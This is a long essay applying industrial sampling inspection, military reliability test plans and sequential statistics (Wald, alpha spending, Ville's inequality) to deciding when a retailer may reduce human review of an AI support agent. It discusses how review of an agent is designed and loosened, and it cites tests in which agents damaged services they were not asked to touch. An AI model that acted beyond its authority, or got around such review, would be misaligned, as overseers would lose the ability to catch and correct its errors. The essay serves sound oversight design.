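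Lieberman and Solomon's multi-level version of 1955 extended the plan in the opposite direction, letting inspectors sample less and less as the clean record grows. After 99 clean actions in the 10% sample, for instance, the retailer could drop to 1%. When inspectors find a defect, they go back up one level, or straight back to full inspection in a "tightened" variant from 1957. If an agent started getting every action wrong while reviewers were checking 1%, about 99 errors would escape on average before full review returned under the tightened variant, and about 108 if reviewers first went back to 10%. Most of these errors escape because of the 1% sampling rate, which both versions share.

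These plans are still used as standards. *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* includes CSP-1, CSP-2 and other variants taken from an American military standard. One variant, for short production runs, allows a shorter clean run.

### The military switching rules

Dodge's plan switches between two levels of inspection based on the results for single items. The American armed forces adopted a slower system based on the results for whole lots. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), known as MIL-STD-105D, was mandatory for the Army, Navy and Air Force. It covered data, records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods.

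The buyer chooses an acceptable quality level, the highest average percentage of defects that counts as satisfactory. Tables then give the sample size for each lot and the number of defects at which to reject the lot. Three sets of tables cover normal, tightened and reduced inspection. Inspectors start with the normal set and switch between sets according to fixed rules.

| Change | Trigger in the 1963 standard |
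|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject 2 out of 5 consecutive lots |
| Tightened to normal | They accept 5 consecutive lots |
| Normal to reduced | All of these: they have accepted the last 10 lots or more under normal inspection; the total number of defects in those samples is within a tabulated limit; production is steady; the responsible authority wants reduced inspection |
| Reduced to normal | Any of these: they reject a lot; a sample falls between the limits for acceptance and rejection; production becomes irregular or delayed; other conditions justify it |
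| Tightened to no further acceptance under the standard | 10 consecutive lots remain on tightened inspection |

The rules make it much harder to reduce inspection than to restore it. A good record only makes a supplier eligible for reduced inspection, which the authority may still refuse, but one rejected lot requires a return to normal inspection. GitLab advises the reverse for agents, that a team should regularly justify not widening an agent's autonomy.

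Two other rules address problems that the retailer will face. Repaired and resubmitted lots don't count towards the five acceptances that end tightened inspection, so a supplier can't improve its record by resubmitting them. Reduced inspection also returns to normal when production becomes irregular, even if nobody has found a defect. The equivalent for an agent would be to restore normal review whenever its model, instructions or workload changes, without waiting for an error.

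To see how strict the rules are, suppose the retailer has already moved to sampling and treats each day's actions as a lot. Reviewers check 80 actions at random and accept the day if they find at most two errors. (These numbers are invented.) An agent with a 1% error rate passes on 95% of days, and one with a 3% error rate passes on 57%. The better agent needs about 13 days on average to collect ten acceptances in a row. The worse one would need more than 650, even without interruptions from tightened inspection, which it has a 72% chance of triggering in any five days. The limit on total defects makes reduced inspection even harder to reach.

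This protection requires 800 reviewed actions over ten days at 80 checks a day, about eight times Dodge's minimum. Even normal inspection only samples each lot, so the rules don't cover when to give up full review. Once some other method had justified that step, they would help the retailer decide whether to check 80 actions a day or 30.

Later editions have stricter rules for suppliers whose lots are rejected repeatedly. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) suspends acceptance once inspectors have rejected five lots under tightened inspection, and resumes it only after the supplier has taken corrective action. The department cancelled that standard in 1995. Under the standard's successor, *MIL-STD-1916*, a supplier must have five consecutive lots accepted and also correct the cause of the defects before it can leave tightened inspection.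 Requiring a correction as well as good results is sensible for agents too, because a run of clean actions may only mean that difficult requests have stopped arriving for a while.

### Perfect inspectors and repairable defects

All these calculations assume that inspectors miss nothing. Girshick says that fully inspected lots are "presumably" free of defects, and the 1963 standard defines average outgoing quality as if inspectors had replaced every defective item in a rejected lot. If reviewers miss some errors, Dodge's limit no longer holds. Suppose the retailer's reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the actions they check. If the agent's error rate is 3%, they find errors in only 2.4% of the actions they check, return to sampling too soon, and let errors through in 1.7% of all actions. If the rate is 10%, they stay on full review almost all the time and still let errors through in 2% of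 actions. At 20%, they let errors through in 4%. Once the agent's error rate passes about 6%, the share of actions with uncaught errors keeps rising with it, because even full review misses one error in five.

A clean run is also weaker evidence when errors cluster. At five actions per conversation, 99 actions are about 20 conversations. If the agent misunderstands 3% of its customers and gets all five actions wrong for each of them, its error rate is still 3% of actions, but its chance of 20 clean conversations is 54%. The earlier figure of 4.9% applies only if actions are independent. The retailer could reduce this problem by counting clean conversations instead of clean actions.

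The last assumption is that inspectors can correct the errors they find. Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, restricts Dodge's plan to inspection that does not destroy the item. Checking an agent's action destroys nothing, but it must happen while the error can still be corrected. A reviewer can correct a proposed refund but may be unable to restore an account that was deleted a day earlier. For errors that cannot be undone, the share that does damage is *p*, however many actions the retailer reviews afterwards. The retailer therefore needs to hold sampled actions for approval before they take effect, as it did under full review.

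The retailer's single error rate does not reflect how serious each error is. The 1963 standard sorts defects into critical, major and minor classes and applies the switching rules to each class separately. For critical defects, those likely to endanger people or disable a major piece of equipment, the authority may require inspection of every unit, however good the supplier's record. The retailer could likewise keep a separate count for each type of action and continue to require human approval for every large refund and account deletion.

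## Proving hardware reliable before acceptance, 1950s to 1990s

A factory inspector can usually see at once whether an item is defective, but no inspection on delivery can reveal whether a working radio will later break down after 40 hours in an aircraft. The American armed forces had this problem with much of their electronic equipment after the Second World War. In 1952 the Department of Defense and the electronics industry formed the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE). Its 1957 report recommended that buyers state the reliability they needed as a number, and that manufacturers prove it by running sample equipment under realistic conditions before the services accepted the product.

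Benjamin Epstein and Milton Sobel worked out much of the necessary statistics in the 1950s. They studied equipment with a constant failure rate, which is as likely to break down in the next hour when it is old as when it is new. Only the total operating time and the number of failures matter in such a test, so ten radios running for 100 hours each provide as much evidence as one radio running for 1,000 hours.

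According to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), by the 1960s the field was dividing between engineers who specified and demonstrated reliability and others who modelled the physical causes of failure. The first group's methods became standard plans in MIL-STD-781, which the Department of Defense issued in the 1960s and revised several times. The department later collected them in MIL-HDBK-781A, *Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments for Engineering, Development, Qualification, and Production*. By then the plans were only guidance, and a contractor could ignore any contract clause that cited the handbook as a requirement.

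### A test of fixed length

These plans measure reliability as mean time between failures (MTBF), the long-run average operating time per failure. The buyer chooses an acceptable MTBF and a lower, unacceptable one. The discrimination ratio is the acceptable MTBF divided by the unacceptable one. The retailer's figures fit this scheme if actions replace hours. An agent with a 1% intervention rate averages 100 actions between interventions and one with a 3% rate averages about 33, so the discrimination ratio is 3. A ratio closer to 1 requires a longer test.

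In one of the handbook's worked examples, a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours is acceptable and 500 is not, and the buyer and the manufacturer each take a 20% risk of a wrong decision. Under the resulting plan, the equipment runs for 3,900 hours in total and is accepted if there are at most five failures.

If the true MTBF is θ, the number of failures in *T* hours has a Poisson distribution with mean *T*/θ. The chance of passing a plan that allows *c* failures is therefore

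P(pass) = e^(−T/θ) × [1 + (T/θ) + (T/θ)²/2! + … + (T/θ)ᶜ/c!].

Plotting this chance against θ gives the plan's operating characteristic curve.

| True MTBF | Chance of passing the 3,900-hour test |
|---|---|
| 250 hours | 0.2% |
| 500 hours (unacceptable) | 21% |
| 700 hours | 52% |
| 1,000 hours (acceptable) | 80% |
| 2,000 hours | 98.5% |

A buyer using this plan accepts one in five batches of equipment that is just bad enough to be unacceptable. That risk is too high for the retailer. At the lower risks it permits, a test for the same two MTBFs would take about 12,750 hours and allow 17 failures.

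The 3,900-hour plan could also apply to an agent. Suppose the retailer wants a separate limit for wrong refunds and considers one per 500 operating hours unacceptable. If the agent takes 20 actions an hour, that is one wrong refund in 10,000 actions. Ten copies of the agent could complete the 3,900 hours in just over 16 days, but they would take 78,000 actions, and a person spending 30 seconds on each would need 650 hours to check them. Software can accumulate operating hours easily, so most of the effort in a demonstration goes into checking whether each action was right.

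A fixed-length plan can fail equipment early, as soon as a sixth failure occurs, but it cannot pass equipment early. Like Schuyler's ordnance officer, a manager who stopped after 3,000 hours because there had been only three failures would not know the test's error rate. The Department of Defense notes that the temptation to stop early is strongest when testing is expensive or a deadline is close, so its handbook includes modified plans with early acceptance times fixed in advance.

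### A sequential test with a maximum length

The handbook's sequential plans use Wald's likelihood ratio, with operating hours in place of inspected items. Epstein and Sobel worked out where to cut off Wald's open-ended test, and the handbook's plans adjust the boundaries to compensate for the cutoff.

In one example, the government buys 40 units of an aircraft component each month. An MTBF of 100 hours is acceptable and 50 is not, and the nominal risks of rejecting acceptable components and accepting unacceptable ones are 20% each. A month's production passes after 140 test hours if there are no failures, after 209 if there is one, and so on up to a maximum of 487 hours. Failures occur at 50, 90, 120, 250 and 390 hours, and the components pass at 487. If the fourth failure had come at 150 hours instead of 250, the plan would have rejected them at once, because it rejects any month's production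 with four failures by 173 hours.

A fixed-length plan with the same nominal risks would have passed these components at 390 hours, so the sequential plan is not always quicker. The pass also shows only that, at 80% confidence, the true MTBF is at least 52.3 hours, barely above the unacceptable 50. Two MTBFs define each plan, and the Department of Defense tells users not to quote either as an estimate of what the equipment achieved.

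The handbook's Test Plan V-D has a discrimination ratio of 3, the same as the retailer's. Multiplying the plan's standard times by 33.3 actions gives a rule that reviewers could follow.

| Interventions so far | Loosen review at action | Keep full review if the latest intervention came by action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | – |
| 1 | 180 | – |
| 2 | 235 | 19 |
| 3 | 290 | 74 |
| 4 | 345 | 129 |
| 5 | 345 | 184 |
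| 6 | 345 | 239 |
| 7 | – | 345 |

This test always ends within 345 actions, partly because it passes every agent still undecided at that point, even one with six interventions. Its risk of error is about 11% in each direction, so it would wrongly loosen review about twice as often as the retailer allows.

The handbook also has a plan for testing every unit throughout a production run, designed to keep a long good record from hiding a later drop in quality. Suppose equipment has run for 100 times its unacceptable MTBF with 50 failures, which is exactly the acceptable rate. The plan's rejection line at that point is 74.5 failures, so if quality then collapsed, testers who kept adding to the old total would need 25 more failures to reject the equipment. To prevent this delay, the handbook adds a second line 5.67 failures below the first. When the total is below the second line, testers plot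 the next failure on that line and continue counting from there. Seven failures in quick succession are then enough for rejection, however long the good record was. The retailer could use the same method after loosening review, so that months of good results would not delay its response to a later decline.

### Plans that allow no failures

The simplest demonstration plan requires *N* trials without a failure. The retailer finds *N* by setting the chance of a clean run at the unacceptable rate *p* equal to α:

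(1 − p)ᴺ = α, which gives N = ln α / ln(1 − p).

With *p* at 3% and α at 5%, *N* is 98.4, so the agent must complete 99 clean actions, the same run length as in the example of Dodge's plan.

The zero-failure plan requires fewer clean actions than the 142 that Wald's test requires, even though both tests limit the chance of wrongly loosening review to about 5%. Under the zero-failure plan, an agent can pass only with a perfect record, so the whole 5% risk comes from perfect records. Under Wald's test, an agent that needs intervention on 3% of its actions has only a 1.3% chance of passing with a perfect record, and most of the remaining risk comes from agents that pass after one or more interventions.

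The shorter test is more likely to fail a good agent. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 99 clean actions is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, so the plan keeps 63% of acceptable agents under full review, when the retailer permits 10%. For a 90% chance of passing, an agent would need a true rate of about 0.1%, which is 28 times lower than the rate the test is meant to exclude. A zero-failure plan makes sense if the retailer expects its agent to be that good, or if needless review costs it very little.

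For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the formula simplifies to the rule of three, *N* ≈ 3/*p*. Conversely, after *N* trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*N*.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

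Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, use the rule to decide how many runs they need to test AI agents that configure computer networks. They want to know how often an agent damages a service it was not asked to touch. They found no such damage in their pilot, which had 20, 6 or 4 runs per condition, depending on the experiment. By the exact formula, 20 clean runs are consistent with a damage rate of up to 14%, and 4 with a rate of up to 53%. Small samples can still reveal large differences. An agent using an unrestricted command line failed all six runs of one task, while an agent using a structured interface completed all six.

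Manufacturers sometimes start instead from how often good equipment should pass, and choose the length of a clean run to match. In the handbook's MTBF assurance test, a unit must run for a set time without failure at some point within a window twice as long. If the set time is 0.212 times the minimum MTBF, a unit at that minimum passes 98% of the time. If the retailer sets the minimum at 100 actions between failures, its agent must complete 21 clean actions in a row within the first 42. An agent with a 1% failure rate would pass 98% of the time, and one with a 3% rate would pass 86%. The handbook recommends this test for production units whose design has already passed a qualification test, and tells manufacturers to pool the results across units. A company without such earlier evidence should base the length of its clean run on the unacceptable rate.

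### Plans that allow some failures

Allowing a few failures gives good agents a better chance, at the cost of a longer test. The required length follows from a link between counting failures and waiting for them. There are at most *c* failures in *T* hours exactly when failure number *c* + 1 comes after *T*. The time until that failure is the sum of *c* + 1 independent exponential waiting times, and twice this sum divided by the MTBF has a chi-square distribution with 2(*c* + 1) degrees of freedom. To limit the chance that unacceptable equipment passes to α, the test must therefore last

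T = θ₁ × χ²(1 − α; 2c + 2) / 2,

where θ₁ is the unacceptable MTBF and χ²(1 − α; 2c + 2) is the value that the chi-square distribution exceeds with probability α. With no failures allowed and α at 5%, the chi-square value is 5.99 and half of it is 3.0, which is the rule of three again.

The formula also gives a confidence limit for a finished fixed-length test. If the retailer had planned to review 500 actions and its reviewers intervened in four, the chi-square value for *c* = 4 is 18.3. Half of that is 9.15, which divided by 500 gives 1.8%. At 95% confidence, the agent's true intervention rate is below 1.8%, compared with an observed rate of 0.8%.

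The chi-square formula slightly overstates the number of actions needed because it treats them as continuous time. Exact binomial calculations for the retailer give the plans below, each of which limits the chance of wrongful loosening to 5%.

| Interventions allowed | Actions to review | Chance that an agent at 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 37% |
| 1 | 157 | 53% |
| 2 | 208 | 65% |
| 3 | 257 | 74% |
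| 5 | 348 | 86% |
| 7 | 436 | 93% |

Only the last of these plans meets both of the retailer's requirements, and it is the fixed-size test that Wald's method improved on. The retailer has to choose a plan before the test begins. If it starts with the 99-action plan, sees one intervention and extends the test to 157 actions, an agent with a 3% intervention rate passes 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

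### Adding prior knowledge

Testing a missile or a reactor component for thousands of hours is expensive, and engineers usually already know something about its reliability from similar designs and tests of its parts. In Bayesian demonstration, the tester uses that knowledge to assign a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. The tester then updates those probabilities with the results and accepts the equipment once the probability that its failure rate is low enough reaches a chosen level.

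The retailer's 5% is the chance that an unacceptable agent would pass, but a Bayesian result gives the chance that this particular agent is unacceptable, given its record. Managers often want the second figure, which requires a prior.

To see how much the prior matters, suppose the retailer is certain that its agent's true rate is either 1% or 3%. The test multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by Wald's likelihood ratio, which is 7.5 after 99 clean actions.

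| Probability before the test that the agent is at 1% | After 99 clean actions | Clean actions needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 252 |
| 50% | 88% | 145 |
| 90% | 99% | 37 |

A sceptical manager and an optimistic one would demand very different amounts of evidence, even if they agreed on everything else. The optimist would loosen review after 37 clean actions, a run that an agent with a 3% error rate completes 32% of the time. That is reasonable if nine in ten of the agents the retailer considers are good. A record of its past agents might support that figure, but a supplier's assurance would not.

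Even a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely affects the conclusions. It requires 98 clean actions to give a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3%, almost the same number as the zero-failure plan. But after 99 clean actions, it gives only a 50% chance that the next 99 will also be clean. More informative priors often work like extra data. If the retailer gave full weight to 98 clean actions at another company, it could loosen review before its own agent had done anything. The safest course is to publish the prior with the result and show how the decision changes under a more sceptical one.

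### Failure rates too low to test

In the 1980s and early 1990s, computers were taking over flight controls and other life-critical functions, and some of these systems needed failure rates far below those in the military test plans. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing could establish such rates.

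Their main example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means a mean time between failures of about 10 billion hours. A test of one copy would take over a million years on average to produce one failure. Testing 10 copies would take about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would take about 114 years. One failure would still be too little data for a reliable decision.

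Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from reliability growth, the improvement that comes from finding and fixing faults during testing. They took data from an earlier experiment on six programs and assumed, generously, that the observed trend would continue indefinitely. They projected that one program would reach the required reliability only after 23 faults were removed, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the other five ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

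The other was redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together about three times in a trillion. At one execution a second, the system's chance of failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as one in 100. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Proving that simultaneous failures are rare enough requires as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system.

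*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts that Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion about ultra-high dependability in 1993. In the Bayesian form of the argument, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has about an even chance of running for another *t*, given almost no prior knowledge. If engineers test a system for 1,000 hours and want even odds that it will survive the next million, their prior must contribute the equivalent of 999,000 failure-free hours, so the test has almost no effect on what they believe.

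Testing can take much less time than operation if a system acts rarely and each test is quick. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their example falls from over a million years to 16 days. They add that few real-time systems are like this and that checking each answer may take longer than producing it. An agent's rare but drastic actions might be tested this way if a company could simulate the situations that lead to them and had a program to judge the results.

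Another response is to rely on reasoning about the design. If a mathematical proof makes engineers 99% sure that a program contains no faults, they have a reason to trust it that no test could provide. Butler and Finelli accept that developers of life-critical software have to depend on such arguments, but point out that experiments cannot confirm them at very low failure rates. This approach is less available for AI. Chen, Bastani and Tsao (*On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, 1995) observed that planning programs may fail because of their intrinsic characteristics even after programmers have removed every bug.

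Finally, engineers can set a lower reliability target. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that anyone can claim only "relatively modest" levels of reliability with scientific justification. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

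The retailer's basic test is easily feasible because a failure rate of 1% of actions is very high by these standards. Testing for disastrous errors is harder. To show at 95% confidence that the agent wrongly deletes an account in fewer than one in a million actions, reviewers would have to check about 3 million actions and find no such deletion, which would take 25,000 hours at 30 seconds per action. Removing the agent's permission to delete accounts, or keeping human approval for that one action, would take much less work.

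### What carries over to AI agents

The hardware plans depend on decisions engineers make before any calculation, such as what counts as a failure and how hot the test chamber should be. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of AI reliability likewise means something only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. They recommend documenting all three in a "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy.

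| | Hardware under the military handbook | The retailer's support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A relevant failure of the equipment during the test | A wrong outcome, but also a correct one reached by breaking a rule or exceeding the agent's authority |
| Operating conditions | Temperature, vibration, humidity and electrical stress that match the equipment's missions | The mix of customers and requests, the tools available, and attempts to manipulate the agent |
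| Exposure | Operating hours | Task-hours, tool calls or actions |
| Evidence | A demonstration test before acceptance | Tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards |

The retailer's count would depend on how it defined failure. Pan, Hong and Xie treat an agent's behaviour as reliable when it recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. If the retailer recorded every such handover as an intervention, it would penalise the agent for caution, and developers might respond by making it hand over fewer cases. A refund that the agent had no authority to issue should count as a failure even if the customer received the right amount. Chen and colleagues' 1995 definition also requires the system to plan and carry out its response before a deadline.

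A failure rate applies only to the conditions that produced it. If the retailer's 99 clean actions all came from a quiet week of address changes, they are weak evidence about refunds in December. Hardware engineers also stress equipment deliberately to expose weak parts, for example by cycling it between −54°C and +85°C. Pan, Hong and Xie suggest reworded requests, failing tools and corrupted memory as equivalents for agents. These tests find faults quickly, but their failure rates don't belong in the formulas above unless somebody knows how often such conditions arise in normal use.

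The assumption that failures are independent is harder to carry over. In records of self-driving cars tested in California between 2017 and 2019, Waymo's cars appeared to leave autonomous mode about 2% less often per mile each month. But the monthly counts varied twice as much as a Poisson model allows, and the trend could not be distinguished from zero after Pan, Hong and Xie corrected for this. If the retailer's interventions were equally uneven, it would need roughly twice as many actions for the same confidence. Pan, Hong and Xie also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a retailer that used one agent to check another could not simply multiply their error rates.

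Their proposals are still largely untested on agents. Their three cases, the car records, an image classifier and a simulated driving system, involve no agents that use tools. They say that no public collection of field data yet records agents' failures together with the amount of work done, the software version and the permissions in force. A failure rate can't be calculated without the amount of work done, which published accounts of agent incidents usually omit. A company that reviews every action already knows how much work its own agent has done. Their proposals would still require human approval for irreversible actions until field experience has shown that the controls on those actions work.

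## Why repeated looks at the data mislead, and the corrections found since 1952

Hardware buyers fixed the length of a test in advance, but a company reviewing an AI agent is more likely to have a dashboard that updates after every action. Suppose the retailer's dashboard shows an ordinary 95% upper confidence limit on the agent's intervention rate, and the manager loosens review as soon as that limit falls below 3%. This rule is less strict than a demonstration plan, which passes an agent only if the same limit is below 3% when the test ends. The retailer had to pick one plan and keep to it, but the manager is in effect running all of them at once and acting on whichever passes first.

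If the agent's true rate is 3%, any loosening is wrong. The manager's risk then grows as follows.

| Interventions so far | Action at which the limit falls below 3% | Chance of first passing here | Chance of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 157 | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 208 | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 257 | 1.3% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 303 | 1.1% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 348 | 0.9% | 12.7% |
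| 6 | 392 | 0.8% | 13.5% |
| 7 | 436 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

The risk is the intended 5% at the first opportunity, but it nearly triples by action 436, the only point at which the fixed-size test allows a decision.

The risk of wrongly passing an agent keeps rising because a failed test leads to another test, while a pass ends full review. Tests at actions 99 and 157 are each wrong about 5% of the time, but on partly different records. An agent that passes by luck at 99 leaves full review before later actions can expose it, while one that fails stays under review and gets another chance at 157. Looking at the data adds risk only when a record could newly pass, so the manager could read the dashboard a hundred times between actions 100 and 156 without adding any.

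Peeking is tempting because it also helps good agents pass sooner. An agent with a true rate of 1% has a 58% chance of passing by action 157 under the manager's rule and a 95% chance by action 436. The fixed-size test passes it 93% of the time, and only at the end. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* argues that peeking likewise raises researchers' chance of finding real effects as well as false ones. The corrections below are meant to keep most of that speed without the extra risk of passing bad agents.

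### Robbins's warning and the 1969 table

The American mathematician Herbert Robbins described the extreme case in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). An unscrupulous experimenter wants an unwary statistician to reject a true hypothesis, so he keeps sampling until an ordinary test gives the answer he wants. The test adds up *n* observations, whose expected value is zero if the hypothesis is true, and rejects the hypothesis if the sum exceeds *a* times its standard deviation. With *a* at 3.09, a test at one fixed *n* rejects a true hypothesis only once in a thousand times. But the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far random sums stray from their expected value, implies that if sampling never ends, the sum will exceed the threshold repeatedly, however large *a* is, so the experimenter is certain to get his rejection eventually.

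Crossing a fixed threshold can take a long time. The theorem puts the largest excursions at about √(2 ln ln *n*) standard deviations, which reaches 1.96, the usual two-sided 5% threshold, at around 920 observations, but does not reach 3.09 until about 10⁵¹. A strict threshold therefore gives substantial protection in practice, even though it gives none if testing continues forever.

Robbins's simplest remedy was to fix the sample size in advance. He thought this too rigid for much practical work and suggested setting a minimum and a maximum instead, close enough together to limit how much repeated looks could mislead. He also saw that the problem can arise without dishonesty, since the experimenter and the statistician "are often the same person". *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* describes how researchers add participants to a disappointing study and test again,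 often believing that this is a legitimate way to increase its statistical power.

Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the size of the effect in 1969. The next table shows the chance that a test will reject a true hypothesis at some point if researchers look at equal intervals and never adjust the threshold. The figures for up to 20 looks come from the University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023), and the two for more than 20 looks come from lecture notes by the statistician Zhang.

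| Looks at the data | Nominal 5% test | Nominal 1% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 6.4% |
| 50 | 32% | – |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

Unequal intervals between looks can raise the chance of a false rejection further. If researchers look after 10 observations and again after 10,000, the early data make up almost none of the later total, so the two tests are nearly independent and the chance is 9.75%, compared with 8.3% for two equally spaced looks.

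Armitage and his colleagues also studied pass-or-fail data. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) reproduces this part of their work with a simulation that tests after every toss whether a coin is fair. At a nominal 5% significance level, the test wrongly rejects a fair coin about 17% of the time within 50 tosses and 26% within 150. The retailer's risk grows more slowly because interventions are rare and the manager is watching only for good news.

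McPherson described the problem to doctors in 1974, in a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits the note as the first to give clinicians one simple table showing how repeated looks raise the risk of a false positive and another showing how to correct for it. With ten planned looks, for example, a significance threshold of 1.07% at each look keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

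### Boundaries for planned looks

Doctors running clinical trials had to look at the data early. The University of Washington describes a trial that tested whether the drug AZT prevents mothers from passing HIV to their infants. The trial was planned for 636 mother-infant pairs, but after 363 births, 40 infants in the placebo group had the virus, compared with 13 in the treated group. Continuing would have meant giving more mothers a placebo. Group-sequential designs allow a few scheduled looks and use thresholds strict enough to keep the total risk of a false positive at its target.

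Statisticians in the 1970s proposed several ways of dividing that risk. The table shows the p-value a result must reach at each of five equally spaced looks, for a one-sided total of 2.5%. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the treatment does nothing.)

| Look | Haybittle–Peto | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.79% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.79% | 0.06% |
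| 3 | 0.1% | 0.79% | 0.42% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.79% | 1.13% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 0.79% | 2.07% |

Pocock's thresholds make early stopping easiest, but a trial that runs to the end must meet a standard three times as strict as an uncorrected test, so it needs more patients. The University of Washington notes that Pocock himself recommends against the procedure. The Haybittle–Peto rule barely changes the threshold at the last look, but because the threshold drops abruptly there, evidence that fell short at the fourth look can weaken and still pass at the fifth. The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds fall as steeply as possible without allowing this.

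The O'Brien–Fleming pattern suits an agent better than Pocock's. Waiting may harm patients in a medical trial, but full review is the safe state for an agent, so waiting takes only staff time. The University of Washington also says that early data are less trustworthy because staff may not yet understand the protocol. New reviewers may likewise take a few weeks to agree on what counts as an error.

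The Haybittle–Peto rule works whatever the timing of the looks, but the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds assume a set number of equally spaced ones. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that restriction with alpha spending. Instead of fixing thresholds, the designer fixes how much of the permitted risk the trial may have used by the time a fraction *t* of the planned data has arrived. The most popular function is

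α*(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(z / √t)],

where Φ is the normal distribution function and *z* is 1.96 for a one-sided total of 5%. Whenever a look takes place, the analyst works out how much risk is newly available and sets the threshold to match.

Suppose the retailer plans for 450 actions. After 150, the function allows a cumulative risk of only 0.07%. An agent at 3% has a 1.04% chance of a perfect record over 150 actions, so even an agent with no interventions must wait. After 300 actions, the allowed risk is 1.6%, and the retailer can loosen review if there have been at most two interventions. At 450 actions, the full 5% is available and the limit is seven. By exact binomial calculation, this plan wrongly loosens review for 4.1% of agents at 3% and passes 92% of agents at 1%. Agents at 1% take 387 actions on average, compared with 274 under Wald's test. In return, the retailer has only two decision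 dates and a firm maximum for planning reviewers' shifts. If a busy week pushes the first decision to action 330, the retailer recalculates the threshold.

Gluud and Thorlund report that American and European drug regulators endorsed designs with pre-specified alpha spending in 1998. These designs still require that the timing of looks not depend on the results. A manager who calls an extra look because the last few days went well violates that requirement.

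### Ville's inequality

If anyone can read the dashboard at any time, the company needs a measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when they choose to look. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains such measures through betting.

Imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets, before each action, that the agent is better than 3%. If the action is clean, the bettor's money is multiplied by 0.99/0.97, a gain of about 2%. If the reviewer intervenes, only a third of it is left. For an agent whose true rate is exactly 3%, the average multiplier is

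0.97 × (0.99/0.97) + 0.03 × (1/3) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.

The bet is fair if the rate is exactly 3%. If the rate is higher, each action multiplies the bettor's money by less than 1 on average, and the bettor tends to lose. The bettor's money after *n* actions equals the likelihood ratio in Wald's test.

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who makes only fair or unfavourable bets, and can never go into debt, has at most a one-in-*c* chance of ever multiplying their starting money by *c*. For *c* = 20, that chance is at most 5%.

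1. Let the bettor stop betting on first reaching 20 and keep the money from then on.
2. Every bet is fair or unfavourable, and deciding when to stop cannot change that. After any number *N* of actions, the bettor's average money is therefore at most 1.
3. Consider the cases in which the bettor has reached 20 by action *N*. The bettor holds at least 20 in each of them and at least zero in all others, so the average is at least 20 × P(reached 20 by *N*).
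4. Combining the last two steps gives P(reached 20 by *N*) ≤ 1/20.
5. This holds for every *N*, however large, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is also at most 1/20.

Statisticians call a measure of evidence an e-process if it is never negative and its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time when the hypothesis under test is true. The likelihood ratio of a 1% rate to a 3% rate is an e-process for the hypothesis that the agent's rate is 3% or worse. The retailer may therefore loosen review as soon as the ratio reaches 20, however often anyone checks it. With a perfect record, the ratio reaches 20 after 147 actions.

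| Interventions so far | Manager's rule (ordinary 95% limit) | Wald's test (ratio of 18) | E-process (ratio of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 142 | 147 |
| 1 | 157 | 197 | 202 |
| 2 | 208 | 252 | 257 |
| 3 | 257 | 307 | 312 |
| 5 | 348 | 416 | 421 |
| Chance that an agent at 3% ever passes | 100% | 5.1% | at most 5% |

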